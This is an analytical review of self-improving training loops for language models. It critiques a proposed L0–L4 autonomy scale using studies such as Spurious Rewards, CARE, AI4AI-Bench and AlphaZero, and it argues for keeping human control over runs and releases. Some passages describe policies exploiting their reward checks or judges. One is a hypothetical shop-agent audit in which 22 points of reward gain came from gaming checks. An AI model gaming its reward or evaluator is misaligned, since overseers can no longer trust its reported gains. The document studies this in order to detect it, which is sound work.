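Even a loop that avoids collapse may stop improving early. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model can improve using only its own verdicts. They used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight whose statement was false, which is impossible. So Bob is a knave, and Ann, who told the truth about him, is a knight. Every puzzle has one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

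The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one repeatedly. The team kept only solutions on which enough of the verdicts agreed, paired accepted solutions with rejected ones, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. More elaborate versions let the model revise its solutions after feedback, repeated the whole procedure, or moved from easy puzzles to hard ones. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, accuracy was as follows:

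| Training | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.0% |
| Own verdicts, one round | 40.7% |
| Own verdicts, with feedback and revision | 42.2% |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 44.1% |
| Own verdicts, easy puzzles first | 44.8% |
| True labels, one round | 46.6% |
| True labels, main comparison | 53.3% |

The best version that relied on its own verdicts achieved 62 per cent of the gain available with true labels, less than a single true-label round achieved. Adding one true-label round after one self-judged round raised accuracy to 53.2 per cent, almost the full gain. That combination solved 30.2 per cent of puzzles with six to eight people, compared with about 20 per cent after repeated self-judged rounds. A fairly small amount of outside evidence therefore made a large difference, especially on hard puzzles.

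The gap nearly disappeared for the larger Gemma 3 12B, which scored 52.8 per cent with feedback and revision, compared with 53.6 per cent with true labels. A single round of self-judging raised the 1B model's score only from 7.8 to 8.4 per cent. Qi and colleagues suggest that self-judging needs a model that can already solve roughly 30 per cent of the puzzles, though three model sizes are weak evidence for a threshold.

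These were not L4 loops, because the researchers supplied the puzzles. They also deliberately excluded tools, environments and other models, so the experiment shows the limits of a model's own verdicts. An interpreter or a proof checker could raise those limits.

Systems that write their own tasks level off too. *StudyBench* (2026) ran five self-improvement methods for longer on Qwen3-8B, using 8 to 614 GPU hours. Three of them, including Intuitor and R-Zero, retrained the model, and two changed only what the model works with when it answers. All five ended in a noisy plateau or a decline. R-Zero used the most computing time but did not reach the highest plateau. The paper concludes that further progress requires changing the loop rather than running it longer.

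*ANCHOR* (2026) tries one such change by having an external model supervise loops like Absolute Zero and R-Zero. This model can give feedback on the task, the reasoning, the plan, the output or the result of running the output. According to the paper, feedback on the verifier's decision critically affects how training develops. That agrees with the results from *SPELL* and the knight-and-knave puzzles, where the loop also lacked evidence about correctness.

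### Decisions that stay with people

CARE, a system for customer service at the food-delivery company Keeta, shows how such a division of work looks in a business. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, set out to replace GPT-5.4 with their own 31-billion-parameter model, which keeps learning from its mistakes in use. Each round has these steps:

1. The current model handles some of the real conversations with customers, and an external frontier model inspects them for failures.
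2. The external model works out whether the fault lay with the customer-service model or with something around it, such as a broken tool. The staff responsible for that component repair it.
3. If the model was at fault, the software cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision, and the external model prepares a correction, which the system verifies.
4. The model trains against a copy of itself that can see the diagnosis and the correction. It has to learn the better decision without seeing either.
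5. The new version takes a simulated test based on the latest company rules. It must at least match the deployed version, then do well in a live comparison with GPT-5.4. Finally, a person approves or refuses its release.

Over five rounds, the share of cases with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42 to 1.97 per cent, while GPT-5.4's share was 4.60 per cent. The inspection that confirms failures also selects those used in training, so the fall may partly reflect adaptation to the inspector's standards. Customer satisfaction is more independent evidence. It began 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's and was 1.7 points above it in the latest period. Jiang and colleagues describe this as parity. Accuracy in the simulated test rose only from 93.0 to 94.1 per cent.

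CARE is not an L4 system because an external model does the judging and staff maintain the tools and company rules, although its experience comes from customers without anyone writing tasks. Jiang and colleagues call it "bounded" and "human-on-the-loop", meaning that updates run automatically against set criteria while people control deployment. Human approval of each release would not by itself rule out L4, because approving a finished model is oversight and doesn't supply training material. Repairing the evaluator or the environment every week is closer to the kind of maintenance that an L4 system is supposed not to need.

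A release decision needs more than one kind of evidence. After its initial training on old conversations, CARE's model completed far more simulated cases than the base model, but it also produced more confirmed failures than either the base model or GPT-5.4. A manager who saw only the simulation results would have thought the model had clearly improved. The live comparison is a further check, because customers can object to something that passes both the simulation and the inspector.

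People also have to keep setting goals, because Keeta can change its rules at any time, including while a model is in use. A refund that was right last month may be wrong today. CARE checks each old failure against the rules in force when it happened and rebuilds the test from the current rules. An L4 system could generate practice tasks for a new refund rule, but it could not learn from its own experience what rule the company wants.

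Limits need similar attention, because a generated curriculum may leave out rare but dangerous situations. Yang and colleagues want audits to check whether the practice tasks cover them. For instance, a policy that scores very well on ordinary refunds may never have trained on a case involving a stolen account. People can require the system to include such cases without writing each task themselves.

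Deciding which new environments to admit is harder to delegate completely. Automatic checks cover only the kinds of fault that reviewers have already seen, and at L4 the generator keeps changing. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing outcomes in generated environments with outcomes in established public ones. People would then decide which differences matter and whether to use the new environments in training, while programs handle routine rejections.

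Somebody must also decide whether a run may continue. The training reward is a poor guide. It jumped at the moment of collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote experiment, and it would be perfect in *SPELL* if the verifier accepted everything. Yang and colleagues call for rules that stop a run when its internal reward rises while performance on outside tasks falls. A program can apply such a rule, but people have to choose the outside tasks, decide how far performance on them may fall, and decide what must change before training resumes. They also need the authority to stop a run that is improving by every measure if the model has begun to behave in ways they did not intend.

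Yang and colleagues would let occasional human reviews veto the loop, if the reviews are independent of the policy, the reward model and the task generator. That independence is hard to maintain when a reviewer cannot check the work unaided. A reviewer who relies on a summary written by the policy or a verdict from its training judge is still using evidence produced inside the loop.

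## What evidence a claimed level needs

Developers who say a training loop needs less human supervision usually support the claim with a higher benchmark score. The higher score is evidence that the policy changed, but not that the new reward or generated tasks caused the change. Experiments with deliberately useless rewards show how misleading a higher score can be.

### Gains from a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps and varied only the reward. The model began with 49.4 per cent on MATH-500 and improved under every rule:

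| Attempts that receive a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Those with the right answer | 29.1 |
| Those matching the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| Those matching a wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The coin toss achieved nearly four-fifths of the majority-vote version's 27-point gain with no information about the answers, so only the remaining six points suggest that the votes were useful. A developer who ran only the majority-vote version could present all 27 points as strong evidence for an L2 method.

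The uninformative rewards nearly always failed on Llama and OLMo models. Shao and colleagues also tested Zuo and colleagues' majority-vote method on several model families, and it often brought no gain outside Qwen.

Rewards set by a coin toss should raise an attempt's probability as often as they lower it, so it is odd that they help at all. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's clipping, which limits how much a token's probability can change. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. A token at 0.9 would have a ceiling of 1.08, but probabilities can't exceed 1, so clipping limits only its decreases. This creates a small net push towards whatever the policy already tends to write.

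In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one such habit is writing Python while reasoning, without running it. The share of answers with code rose from 65 to over 90 per cent during training. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, and answers without it 28.0 per cent. If those rates had stayed the same, raising the share from 65 to 90 per cent would have added about 8 points, and using code on every problem would have added 11.5, so more frequent use of code can't alone account for the 21.4-point gain.

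*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes these results to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed the text of 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of each, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly made calculation problems, the Qwen model improved steadily only with correct rewards. The results of Shao and colleagues on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models, also fit this explanation. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

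Contamination may not be the full explanation either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on prompts made of random tokens. Results differed sharply when the prompts also included an instruction to solve a maths problem, and the same happened with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The paper attributes this to the instruction drawing out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

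The starting score can also be wrong. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards* by Shao and colleagues, with official or standardized results for the same models and found discrepancies. *Spurious Rewards* notes that even an irrelevant prompt can sometimes raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score before any training. A gain measured from a badly prompted baseline includes points that a better prompt would have added without training.

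A developer could expose most false claims of this kind without settling the dispute, by running a control with random rewards, repeating the experiment on a second model family, and testing on some problems newer than the model.

### Better odds or a wider reach

A real gain may mean that training has enabled a policy to solve new problems, or only that it has made the policy more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. A loop that only improves reliability will eventually stop improving, however well it scores before then.

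Two measures help to separate these cases. Take n attempts at a problem, of which c are right, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a:

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

G-Pass@k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Suppose that 3 of 10 attempts are right and k is 2. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, 21 have no right answer, 21 have one, and 3 have two. Pass@2, the chance that at least one of two attempts is right, is therefore 24/45, or 0.533. This matters to a programmer who can test both and keep the one that works. Someone who has to act on each answer without checking it needs G-Pass@2, the chance that both are right, which is only 3/45, or 0.067.

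A model can improve on Pass@1 and get worse on Pass@k at large k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90 per cent on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Average Pass@1 rises from 10 to 45 per cent. With 64 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model can solve only one.

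Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RLVR models led at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. Lucky guesses can inflate such results, so the team checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school questions. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

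It is generous to call some of these problems "already solvable". A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 64 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Raising the success rate per attempt to one half would be a large gain for anyone who uses the model, even though the problem already counted as solvable.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems that the base model solves only occasionally, where training can eliminate a rare but correct approach. It proposes a way to protect these approaches, but does not claim that the method finds new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that standard RLVR tends to stay within what the base model can already solve, because training has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. But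 it argues that a suitable curriculum can extend what the model can solve.

There is some evidence that RLVR can do more than Yue and colleagues found. After training with correct rewards on the new calculation problems in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exceeded its best-of-sixteen score from before training, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not. But sixteen attempts are too few to show what the original model could solve. Yue and colleagues studied methods with fixed problem sets, so their results don't show that an L3 system must have the same limit. A developer who claims that generated tasks extend a policy's abilities should report Pass@k at large k for both the original and the trained model.

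### Policy, feedback and experience

Yang and colleagues ask for separate evidence about three objects: the capability of the policy, the fidelity of the feedback and the quality of the experience. A policy may improve despite a poor reward, and a sound reward can't make up for tasks that teach nothing. They set out the minimum evidence for each level as follows:

| Level | Policy | Feedback | Experience |
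|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Held-out tests under a fixed protocol | Quality, agreement and coverage of human labels | Separate training and test items |
| L1 | Tests in the same field and in others, with an external evaluator | Accuracy, calibration, robustness and bias of the training evaluator on separate data | Coverage of the supplied tasks, and shifts in them |
| L2 | Held-out tests, with checks of stability or reasoning where relevant | An audit suited to the source of the reward | Generalization across fixed tasks and environments |
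| L3 | Frozen tests separate from the generated tasks | Agreement with an independent checker or occasional human audits | Diversity, difficulty, novelty, validity and transfer |
| L4 | External tests throughout the run | Drift between internal reward and external results | Stability and diversity over time, with components frozen in turn |

*Disjoint judges* matter most at L1. If one judge supplies both the reward and the final score, the policy can learn to exploit that judge's weaknesses, which then raises its final score. It is better to take the final score from a judge in another model family, but Zhou's experiment showed that different judges can accept the same wrong answers. It is safer to have people mark some of the answers as well.

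*Calibration against a checker* tests confidence rewards. The developer collects, say, 200 answers that the policy gave with 90 per cent confidence and marks them with a reliable program. About 180 should be right. If that number falls to 120 during training while confidence stays at 90 per cent, the reward no longer tracks correctness. Other L2 rewards need different audits. For majority votes, Yang and colleagues suggest varying the number of attempts and the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling. For reference answers, they suggest changing the wording to see whether the reward changes.

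A *solve-rate profile* shows how often a solver succeeds at each generated task. The rates for individual tasks matter because a solver that always succeeds at half the tasks and never at the rest averages 50 per cent but learns nothing from any of them. If the solver is frozen, changes in the profile also show whether the tasks are getting harder. The profile doesn't show whether tasks repeat, so Yang and colleagues also ask for measures of diversity and novelty, and for the share of proposed tasks that the filters reject.

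*Transfer to frozen public environments* tests whether the policy has learned more than patterns specific to one generator. Developers might train an agent in generated applications, then test it on OSWorld, a public benchmark for computer use, with the same set of actions. Good results don't show that the generated environments were valid, so developers have to check them directly.

Freezing one component at a time tests whether the components of an L4 loop depend on each other. The developer repeats the run with the evaluator frozen, then with only the task generator frozen, and compares external scores using the same amount of compute. If freezing the evaluator makes no difference, its adaptation probably contributed little. But one component may compensate for another, so freezing some of them together is also useful.

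### An audit of an imagined L3 system

In a hypothetical example, an agent learns to handle orders in online shops. A generator builds the shops, writes the tasks and supplies the programs that check them. Over 1,000 steps, the agent's average reward rises from 0.45 to 0.80, but its success rate on 400 tasks from a frozen public benchmark rises only from 31 to 32 per cent, a difference of four tasks that could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues treat a persistent gap like this as a warning that doesn't by itself identify the cause.

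The auditors check the reward first. Reviewers who don't know the program's verdicts grade a sample of accepted attempts from early and late in the run. Four per cent of the early ones are wrong, compared with 30 per cent of the late ones. If wrongly rejected attempts are rare, true success rose only from 43 to 56 per cent. The other 22 points of the 35-point rise in the acceptance rate came from the policy learning to exploit the checks.

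Next, the auditors give the early and late tasks to a frozen copy of the original policy and grade its attempts with corrected checks. Suppose it solves 43 per cent of the early tasks and 55 per cent of the late ones. That would mean the tasks have become easier and the trained policy, at 56 per cent, has hardly improved on the original. The flat external score would then be accurate, and more training on the same stream would not help.

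If the original policy solved only 25 per cent of the late tasks, the trained policy's 56 per cent would be a real gain, and the auditors would have to find out why it doesn't transfer to the public benchmark. They could sort the tasks by required skill. If four-fifths of the late tasks are refunds and the public benchmark has few refunds, the curriculum has narrowed. If the range is still broad, the generated shops may be unrealistic. For example, they might all confirm orders immediately, while the benchmark's shops sometimes require the user to log in again.

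Testing the policy in shops from a different builder would narrow this down. A policy that does well in new shops from its own generator but badly in the other builder's shops has probably learned patterns specific to that generator. If it does well in both, the auditors should check whether the public benchmark requires different actions, such as clicking on a page instead of calling a function.

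Repeating the run with the task generator frozen from the start would test the L3 claim itself. If the external score again ends near 32 per cent, changing the tasks brought no measurable benefit. If it falls to 25 per cent, the new tasks were at least preventing a decline.

The auditors should also check more than average success on the public tasks. With ten attempts at each task, they might find that Pass@10 rose from 45 to 60 per cent while average success stayed flat. The policy would then be solving a wider range of tasks, but less reliably, so it would be wrong to describe it as stalled.

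### AI4AI-Bench: changing how a model learns

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can improve a training algorithm when they control neither the evaluator nor the final run. The benchmark has ten research code repositories, each with a different kind of training or model-editing algorithm. An agent has four hours on one graphics processor to change the code, and it can run a quick approximate test any number of times. The researchers then take only the code, run it from scratch for up to twelve hours, and score the resulting model with a fixed evaluator that the agent cannot access.

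The original code goes through the same procedure and defines a score of 0.1. A model with no useful information scores 0, and a perfect result scores 1. For most tasks, a result above the baseline is converted as follows:

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (result − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

In one task, the original algorithm trains a model that solves 17 per cent of Sokoban puzzles, in which a player pushes boxes into place. A submission that raised this to 54.9 per cent scored 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.379/0.83, or 0.51.

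Chi and colleagues tested six systems at various levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 29 configurations. The mean score was 0.166, and 124 of the 290 results fell below the original code's score of 0.1. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 0.250. The scale partly explains the low scores, since a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hardly achieve a perfect score on hard programming problems. The benchmark has no human comparison. Each configuration tried each task only once, so small differences may be noise.

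The agents' changes are more informative. A separate language model could classify 263 submissions. Of these, 141 changed only things such as training time, learning rate or the choice of saved model. The other 122 changed how the model learns, through its objective, supervision, update rule or data. The first group averaged 0.126 and the second 0.226. Without the Sokoban task, the averages are 0.128 and 0.182. Stronger systems made the second kind of change more often, so the gap does not measure the effect of the changes alone.

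Higher reasoning effort raised the share of submissions that changed the learning process from 8 to 64 per cent, and the mean score from 0.094 to 0.196. The perfect Sokoban results came from agents that started with imitation. They generated puzzles, labelled each step with the best move and trained the model on those labels, whereas the original code used GRPO. This was a real improvement on the task, but it depended on a solver that could already find the best moves.

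Yang and colleagues describe AI4AI-Bench as a test of one component of recursive improvement, and say that success on it would not establish an autonomous loop. An L4 system must also keep its evaluator useful. In *EvalResearchBench*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents build evaluators for coding, office work and reasoning, then compared the results with 14 existing benchmarks. The evaluator that did best on the benchmarks available during development did not do best on those the researchers had kept hidden, and a sample of public tasks chosen by people remained a strong competitor. The agents repaired many faults in pilot tests, but some finished evaluators still cut answers short or let a few questions dominate the score.

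## Whether two axes fit on one scale

Yang and colleagues treat reward and experience as two axes, but their five levels put both on a single line. L0 to L2 mark progress on reward, L3 marks progress on experience, and L4 combines the two. This arrangement depends on three premises:

- Reward and experience are distinct enough for a method to change one and leave the other alone.
- A method at L3 has gone further than a method at L2.
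- A method's level indicates how much of its training people still control.

### Tests and opponents belong to both axes

The formula for expected reward has separate symbols for reward and experience, but one piece of training software can affect both. Suppose a policy writes a function that identifies leap years, and the function passes every test. Somebody then adds a test for 1900, which was not a leap year. If the function fails the new test, its score drops from 1 to 0, so the test changes the reward. In RLEF, the policy also reads the results of public tests before it revises its program, so if the new test is public, it would change the policy's experience too.

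Game opponents also affect both experience and reward. As SPIRAL's opponent improves, the policy faces new positions, and moves that used to win begin to lose. Yang and colleagues place SPIRAL on the reward axis because of the game's result and on the experience axis because of self-play.

Rescoring a recorded attempt helps to separate the two roles, supplying experience and determining reward. Under the rules, a recorded game has the same winner whoever made the opponent's moves, so the opponent is part of the experience and the rules determine the reward. A recorded program can get a different score under a new test, so the test is part of the reward. If the policy also reads the test result, the test is part of the experience too. The premise therefore holds for roles, although one object can have both.

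The experience axis also has to be limited to tasks and environments. In a table of which methods adapt their reward, environment and tasks, Yang and colleagues mark STaR (2022) as adapting its tasks at least in part. But STaR uses fixed questions and generates only the reasoning, which it keeps when the answer is right. Every policy generates its own attempts, so if generated reasoning counted as new experience, *DAPO* would qualify for L3.

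### A grid instead of a line

The grid below sorts methods by who supplies the reward and who supplies the experience. Two cells contain invented examples.

| Who supplies the reward | People supply tasks and environments | The system generates tasks | The system generates environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, for each task | *DAPO* | Doctors mark answers to model-written questions (invented) | People judge each purchase in a generated shop (invented) |
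| People, once for many tasks | RLHF with a fixed reward model | ZeroGUI, Absolute Zero | PAIRED, POET |
| The training system | Majority voting, Eureka | R-Zero | EvoEnv |

The left column corresponds only roughly to L0, L1 and L2, because L1 and L2 differ in the evidence for the reward as well as in who supplies it. For example, people built the Lean proof checker once for many tasks, but its rewards count as L2.

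The short definition of L3 sets no condition on the reward, so it covers the other six cells. This makes it doubtful that L3 is always a step up from L2. If a model wrote 1,000 medical questions a day and doctors marked eight answers to each, they would have to mark 8,000 answers a day, whereas majority voting at L2 needs no marking.

Yang and colleagues' fuller description of L3 also requires a continuing supply of rewards with little human curation. This would rule out the doctors but not generated tasks with an L1 judge. ZeroGUI generates its tasks, but Yang and colleagues discuss its screenshot judge among the human-grounded evaluators. SCOPE (2026) is similar. One model writes questions based on documents, and a frozen copy of the base model writes a rubric for each question and grades the answers. Both methods rank higher than majority voting on experience and lower on reward.

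### Eureka and PAIRED

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the reward and left the tasks alone. Their 29 tasks involved simulated robots, including hands that had to pass objects or turn a cup. For many of them, the benchmark's own measure recorded only success or failure, which gives a beginner little to learn from. Experts therefore write *shaped rewards*, which give partial credit for progress, such as moving a finger closer to the cup. *Eureka* gives this job to GPT-4:

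1. GPT-4 reads the simulator's code and a description of the task, then writes 16 reward functions.
2. The software trains a policy with each function that runs.
3. A *fitness function* supplied with the benchmark measures how well each policy does the actual task.
4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function and a summary of how its parts changed during training, then writes 16 new versions.

GPT-4 wrote up to 400 reward functions per task, over five searches of five rounds each. According to the abstract, the results beat expert-written rewards on 83 per cent of the tasks. In the detailed results, the same percentage (24 of 29 tasks) covers rewards that were better than or equal to the experts'.

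One of the paper's examples of generated code subtracts a penalty when an object spins faster than 0.5, but the penalty shrinks as the speed increases. Before weighting, it is 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 and only 0.007 at 1.5, so a policy could avoid most of it by spinning the object faster. The fitness function measures the task separately, so the search can keep a reward function with this term if the resulting policy does well and reject it otherwise. People still have to supply the fitness function for every new task.

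PAIRED, from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, generates environments, but people specify the reward for the agents in them. Yang and colleagues mark Eureka as adapting only its reward, and PAIRED as adapting its environment and tasks but not its reward. They nevertheless discuss Eureka alongside methods that construct environments.

Neither Eureka nor PAIRED is ahead on both axes. The methods therefore form a *partial order*, in which some pairs have a clear ranking and others have none. For example, Absolute Zero ranks above a method that uses the same Python checks on a fixed set of exercises, because it automates more on one axis and no less on the other. A single scale would also have to rank Eureka against PAIRED, and that ranking depends on whether automating reward matters more than automating experience.

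### One stored answer, two levels

RLVR with written answers is hard to place on one scale even when the tasks never change. Suppose the stored answer to a problem is 42. DAPO rewards a final answer that matches it, and VeriFree rewards reasoning that makes it probable. Both methods need someone to have worked out the 42, and neither needs any other human judgement. Yet Yang and colleagues put the matching rule at L0 and list "available references" as a source of L2 rewards.

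They concede that a reference written separately for each task stays close to L0, so their distinction seems to depend on whether the answer was already available. But many answers to *DAPO*'s competition problems were already available too. If using an existing answer were enough for L2, much of standard RLVR would move up two levels without any change to its training.

A more useful question is what a person must do before the system can train on the next task. For DAPO and for VeriFree on the same problems, somebody has to solve a new problem or find a solved one. VR-CLI, which rewards plans that make a published chapter more predictable, needs only another book. In Absolute Zero, Python computes the answer. By this standard, both ways of using the 42 belong at the same level. The standard also fits Yang and colleagues' interest in recurring human effort better than a distinction between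 scoring formulas does. However, the algorithm alone doesn't determine a method's level, because the same algorithm may run on data that took very different amounts of work.

### AlphaZero in 2017

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without any human games. Its neural network starts with random parameters. For each position, it outputs a probability for every move, p, and an estimate of the result, v. A search then simulates 800 continuations, guided by the network, and produces improved move probabilities, π. AlphaZero uses them to choose moves for both players. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training minimizes

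loss = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term corrects the estimate of the result. If the network predicted 0.4 and the player lost, this term is (−1 − 0.4)², or 1.96. The second term moves the network's probabilities towards those from the search, and the third penalizes large parameters. The updated network plays the next games, so each improvement also produces a stronger opponent.

AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, and no person graded its moves or chose its practice positions. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours. The fully trained version won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against Stockfish.

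AlphaZero's reward comes from the rules of the game, so it fits L2. Its experience is harder to place because AlphaZero creates the opponents and positions it learns from, but not new games or environments. Every game of chess begins from the same position, and the rules never change. SPIRAL creates its opponents and positions in much the same way, so if it has moved beyond fixed experience, AlphaZero has too. AlphaZero therefore reached the border of L3 several years before RLHF, which is at L1 because of its reward models, became a standard way to train chatbots.

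This shows that the levels are not a sequence that every field must pass through, though it does not refute the definitions, which Yang and colleagues wrote for large reasoning models. Chess has complete rules that a computer can simulate exactly, and the same rules decide who won. A developer who wants an agent to handle refunds must first build a simulated shop and define a good outcome, so an L3 system for refunds would be a greater achievement than an L3 system for chess.

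### The replies to the hard cases

Yang and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They say that the levels are not mutually exclusive, and that methods often fall between them because the parts of a training loop become autonomous at different times. They classify a method by the part that has become less dependent on people, and note what people still supply.

These replies work for AlphaZero and ZeroGUI, whose parts are at different stages. They work less well for the stored 42, because the same human contribution gets two different levels there and calling VeriFree transitional does not explain the difference. The replies also weaken any claim that a whole system "is L3", because the label may describe only its most automated part. A developer who follows Yang and colleagues' own rule has to list the remaining human work next to the level.

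### Control that the levels leave out

Yang and colleagues say that the scale identifies which parts of learning people still control, and that it does not measure capability, reliability or alignment. Even with that limit, "control" is too broad a word for what the levels record.

Suppose a developer starts a run with *DAPO*'s stored answers and leaves for the weekend. Software chooses the settings, ends the run and puts the new model online. The reward is at L0, although nobody controls anything while the run lasts. Another developer runs an L4 loop while engineers watch it, change its computing budget and stop it when they see a problem. People have more control over the L4 run, even though they do less of the work of supplying answers and tasks.

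The levels also leave out the update rule. Yang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an algorithm such as DPO can use preferences from people, a judge or the policy itself. That is a good reason not to infer the reward source from the algorithm. But the algorithm can affect how soon people are needed again, because a fixed set of preferences may go out of date as the policy changes. An agent can also rewrite the update rule, as in AI4AI-Bench, without changing a method's level, because the reward and tasks stay the same.

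Developers can replace some human work with additional computation. Yang and colleagues point out that voting needs several attempts per question, and that generated experience adds the work of writing tasks, checking them and building environments. They want developers to report these requirements along with the gains. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialized chips to play games and another 64 to train the network. Silver and colleagues still fixed the number of training steps at 700,000, planned three reductions in the learning rate, and trained a separate network for each game.

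In AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, a new version had to win at least 55 per cent of its games against the best earlier version before it could generate more training games. Silver and colleagues removed this control in AlphaZero, which always used its latest network. Removing it didn't change who supplies the reward or the experience, so both programs get the same level. For a customer-service model, though, a similar test could decide whether a faulty version reaches the public.

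### From ten levels to four functions

Engineers who study automation have had a similar argument for decades. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote operation of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They described ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a computer acting alone. At the levels between, the computer may suggest an action, wait for approval, or go ahead unless the operator objects in time. The scale fits a single decision well, such as whether to cut a cable.

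*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) considers both which functions to automate and how far to automate each. It distinguishes four functions, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. An underwater vehicle might collect and interpret sonar images automatically while its operator decides whether to cut a cable. An average over the four functions would hide that the operator makes the decision.

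Parasuraman and colleagues also observe that automation changes what people do instead of simply replacing them. The same can happen in training, where a developer who no longer writes tasks may have to inspect generated environments.

Later critics objected to levels more generally. In 2012, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon them. According to *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020), the task force thought levels gave the false impression that a vehicle could stay at one level for a whole mission, and found that using them as a roadmap drew attention to the machine and away from the people working with it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes separate dimensions for automation and human control, so that a design can have a lot of both.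 The closely watched L4 run would be an example.

The industry standard for self-driving cars allows one car to have features at different levels. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) quotes the standard's statement that levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect the manufacturer's intentions. A developer who calls a training loop L3 could likewise be describing a plan, and tests would be needed to show whether the generated tasks are useful.

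Some still defend levels as vital for comparing systems, a view that *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) reports alongside the opposing view that discrete levels are meaningless or even dangerous. Levels are also convenient in experiments, such as the one in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which varied how work was divided between an operator and a computer instead of assigning each task entirely to one or the other. Levels are easier to defend when each one applies to a single function. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) uses five levels for software assistants in cars, but considers them together with characteristics of each function, such as its safety risk and effect on privacy. An assistant might then choose music without asking, but ask before it shares the driver's location.

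### Five training loops as profiles

Yang and colleagues' table of reward, environment and tasks already provides most of a profile. Adding the update and the release of new versions covers two of the controls their levels omit. "Release" here means the decision to put a new version to use, including in training.

| System | Reward | Tasks | Environment | Update | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
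| *DAPO* | Rule compares with stored answers | Fixed collection | Almost none | People set the rule | Not part of the method |
| AlphaZero | Rules of the game | One game, changing opponents | Simulation from fixed rules | People set the rule and schedule | Latest network plays the next games |
| Eureka | GPT-4 writes it, a supplied measure tests it | 29 fixed tasks | Fixed simulators | People set the rule and settings | Highest fitness score selects the reward code |
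| Absolute Zero | Python checks answers | The model writes exercises | Fixed interpreter | People set the rule | Not part of the method |
| CARE | An external model finds and corrects errors | Customers bring them | Live service, which staff repair | People set the method | Tests, then a person's approval |

A profile shows which human contribution will run out or need attention next. DAPO needs more problems with answers. Absolute Zero can write more exercises, but they must fit its Python interpreter and its three exercise types. Eureka can write new reward functions as long as the computing budget lasts, but it needs a new success measure for each new task.

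In all five systems, people set the method that updates the policy. A sixth system that let an agent rewrite that method would have a different entry in this column, even if its level stayed the same.

Profiles also make some changes easier to assess. If Keeta let CARE release a new version without a person's approval, only the last column of the profile would change, and the level would stay the same. A mistake that passed the tests would then reach customers before anyone had a chance to reject it.

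## Other ways to grade a self-improving training loop

A company that stopped requiring a person's approval before each release of its model would keep its level on the L0 to L4 scale. Other gradings register that change but overlook some of what the scale records. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sorted 1,250 papers on two axes. The first is what the system improves:

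| What improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| The system in use, such as its outputs, tools or memory | An agent saves a procedure that worked and reuses it | 393 |
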